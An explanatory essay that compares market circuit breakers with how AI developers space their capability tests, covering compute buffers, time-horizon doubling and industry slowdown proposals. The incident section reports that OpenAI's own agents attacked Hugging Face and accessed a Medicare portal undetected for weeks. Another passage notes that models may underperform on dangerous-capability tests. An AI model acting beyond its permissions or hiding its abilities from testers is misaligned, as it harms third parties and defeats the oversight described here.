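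*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that market-wide trading halts made prices more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but also attracted buyers for the shares that had fallen most. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) covers far more cases, using European data on halts in a sample of 10,000 shares and other instruments over nine months of 2016. Prices were significantly less volatile after a halt, although the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Some of this calm would have come without a halt, since halts occur at the most extreme moments, which usually pass anyway.

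Whether a trading halt helps depends on why prices are falling. If a faulty trading program or a panic has driven them down, a pause gives better-informed buyers time to step in. If the cause is bad news, the shares' value can keep changing during the halt, and the price has to catch up afterwards. Hui Chen, one of the researchers behind the theory, told Vereckey that he saw no obvious sign of a malfunctioning market in March 2020, and that the market would probably have coped without the halts.

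He recommends setting the limit in proportion to the market's normal volatility. In the random model above, an index with a daily standard deviation of 1% would almost never fall 5% in a day, but one with 2.5% would do so about once a month. South Korea's limit may be too tight for its market's volatility. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that on 6 November the country's exchange operator used a circuit breaker for the tenth time that year, after a fall of more than 8%. Regulators could also look for signs of disorder, not just at the price. In the model of *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by volatility pulls prices towards the trigger less than a halt triggered by the price level does.

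### Testing AI systems as they grow

AI companies face a similar choice. There is no natural limit on how fast a system's abilities can grow, so a company that wants to notice a dangerous ability in time has to decide how much growth to allow between tests.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, committed to testing for dangerous abilities each time a model's *effective compute* grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation that training would have taken without any improvement in methods. The tests were meant to trigger well before a model became dangerous, with a sixfold buffer in effective compute.

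The buffer had to be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at 600 units of effective compute, so with a sixfold buffer the test triggers at 100. A model at 99 units passes. By the next test, after a fourfold increase, it has reached 396, and the test triggers. Effective compute can then grow by a factor of only about 1.5 before the ability appears. If it doubles every month, the company has 18 days to finish the tests and stop. With a fourfold buffer, it would have almost no time.

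When tests are tied to growth in training computation, a developer that quadruples the computation tests after the same amount of growth, whether it took a year or three weeks. But a model can improve after its main training, when people refine it, connect it to other software or find better ways to instruct it. Anthropic therefore also planned tests every three months.

These intervals limit the danger only if the tests detect it. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could establish a true upper limit on what a model can do. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may fail a test of an ability it has, and a partly trained model may perform worse than it would after refinement. If a newly discovered weakness could enable a catastrophe, the policy's target was to repair it within, for instance, half the time in which the harm could realistically occur. Chemical plants use the same rule of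 thumb for their automatic safety functions.

Anthropic committed to pausing training if a test triggered before the safeguards for the next level were ready. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes recommendations for the whole industry, with a table that matches capability thresholds to safeguards.

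OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also ties its safeguards to levels of ability. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, and named its first "Critical" model on 1 September. A company that tested only every six months could have gone most of the seven months between those levels without a test.

### How pace changes the time budget

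METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by a *time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR has estimated that the horizon doubles every 207 days over the long run. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires an 80% success rate. The table shows what each figure implies for a developer who tests every 182 days, or half a year.

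| Doubling time | Growth between tests | Test interval that limits growth to 1.8-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 1.8-fold | 182 days |
| 128 days (4.2 months) | 2.7-fold | 113 days |
| 89 days | 4.1-fold | 78 days |

A schedule that was adequate at the slower pace allows more than twice as much growth at the faster one. The estimates are uncertain, however. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It also calls values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. The horizon measures the length of tasks a system can complete, not how much harm it can do, and a particular dangerous skill may improve faster or slower than the horizon.

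Slower development does not lengthen every time budget. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concerns an attack from 11 to 13 July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began. The company learned in August of access to a Medicare portal on 18 June, a delay of at least 44 days. With a doubling time of 89 days, time horizons would have grown by about 40% in 44 days, well within a buffer of a factor of six. But the July attack ended a week before OpenAI identified its source. For harm that develops within days, better monitoring would help far more than a longer doubling time.

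### Whether abilities grow smoothly

Testing AI systems at intervals is useful only if their abilities do not jump between tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) explicitly assumes *approximate continuity*, meaning that general ability will not make large, sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computation and research effort increase gradually. If this assumption holds, developers can find and correct problems in weaker systems before building stronger ones.

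The assumption resembles a Lipschitz bound on abilities as a function of inputs, not time. If AI systems speed up research, inputs may grow faster, and abilities could then rise quickly while still changing smoothly with inputs. An interval measured in effective compute allows for this better than one measured in months.

A smooth rise in general ability can also hide an abrupt rise in a particular skill. Suppose a system must get 20 steps in a row right to complete an attack. If its success rate per step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the attack rises from 1% to 36%. A test of single steps would show steady progress, while a test of the whole attack would show almost no success at first and then a serious danger. The change is still continuous, but it is too steep for widely spaced tests.

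Critics can add that developers build models in separate sizes, so the abilities they observe jump from one model to the next even if the underlying curve is smooth. A new way of using an existing model can also reveal an ability that earlier tests missed. In that case, Anthropic's policy required the company to stop offering the model to new customers. Approximate continuity is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding how often to test, provided developers test for the dangerous skill itself as well as the steps that lead to it. It gives much less assurance that the next test will come in time.

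### Proposals to slow development, and the objections

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. According to ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said his company had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns.

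The most common objection is that rivals may not slow down too. Suppose two developers start level, with systems that double in capability every 89 days, and one slows to a doubling every 207 days. After a year, its systems have improved 3.4-fold and its rival's 17-fold. The slower developer has made its own systems easier to monitor but has not protected anyone from its rival's. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to relax its restrictions in an emergency if a reckless competitor was about to cause a catastrophe.

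Stock markets have less of this problem. Guillaumie and colleagues found that when a share's main exchange halted trading, trading almost stopped on other exchanges that remained open, because investors were waiting for the main exchange to set a price. An AI developer has no comparable reason to wait for a competitor, so a limit on the whole industry needs some way to verify compliance. Evaluators inside the companies might do this, but only in companies and countries that allow them.

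A slowdown also delays benefits, including new defences. A system that can find weaknesses in software can help the software's owners repair them as well as help criminals exploit them. Anthropic noted that more capable models might help prevent catastrophes. If attackers elsewhere keep improving, holding back a defensive tool could increase the danger. Developers can reduce this drawback by giving carefully selected defenders access first, which is a form of staged release. Staged release works best against misuse by customers and does not reduce the risk that someone steals the model.

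Another objection is that the change may come all at once when the limit ends. China's ban on large share sales carried this risk because six months of postponed selling could begin on a single day. In AI, a pause in large training runs would not stop people from building better chips or finding better methods. If these increase effective compute fourfold each year, the first model after a one-year pause could use four times as much as the last, which is one test interval in Anthropic's 2023 scheme. After a two-year pause it could use 16 times as much, well beyond the sixfold buffer. Regulators could avoid the jump by lifting the limit in stages, with tests at each fourfold increase, but developers would then face restrictions for longer than the pause itself.

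Finally, people may not use the time a pause gives them. If a company stops training for six months but still needs 44 days to discover an incident, it is no better off than before. The American exchanges end their trading halts at a set time, whatever traders have learned. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, by contrast, training could resume only once the missing safeguards were in place. OpenAI set a similar condition when it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, according to the Associated Press. Such a condition gives people a reason to do the work, but when a pause costs money every day, the company also has a reason to declare the work finished too soon. Someone outside the company therefore needs to check that the work is finished.
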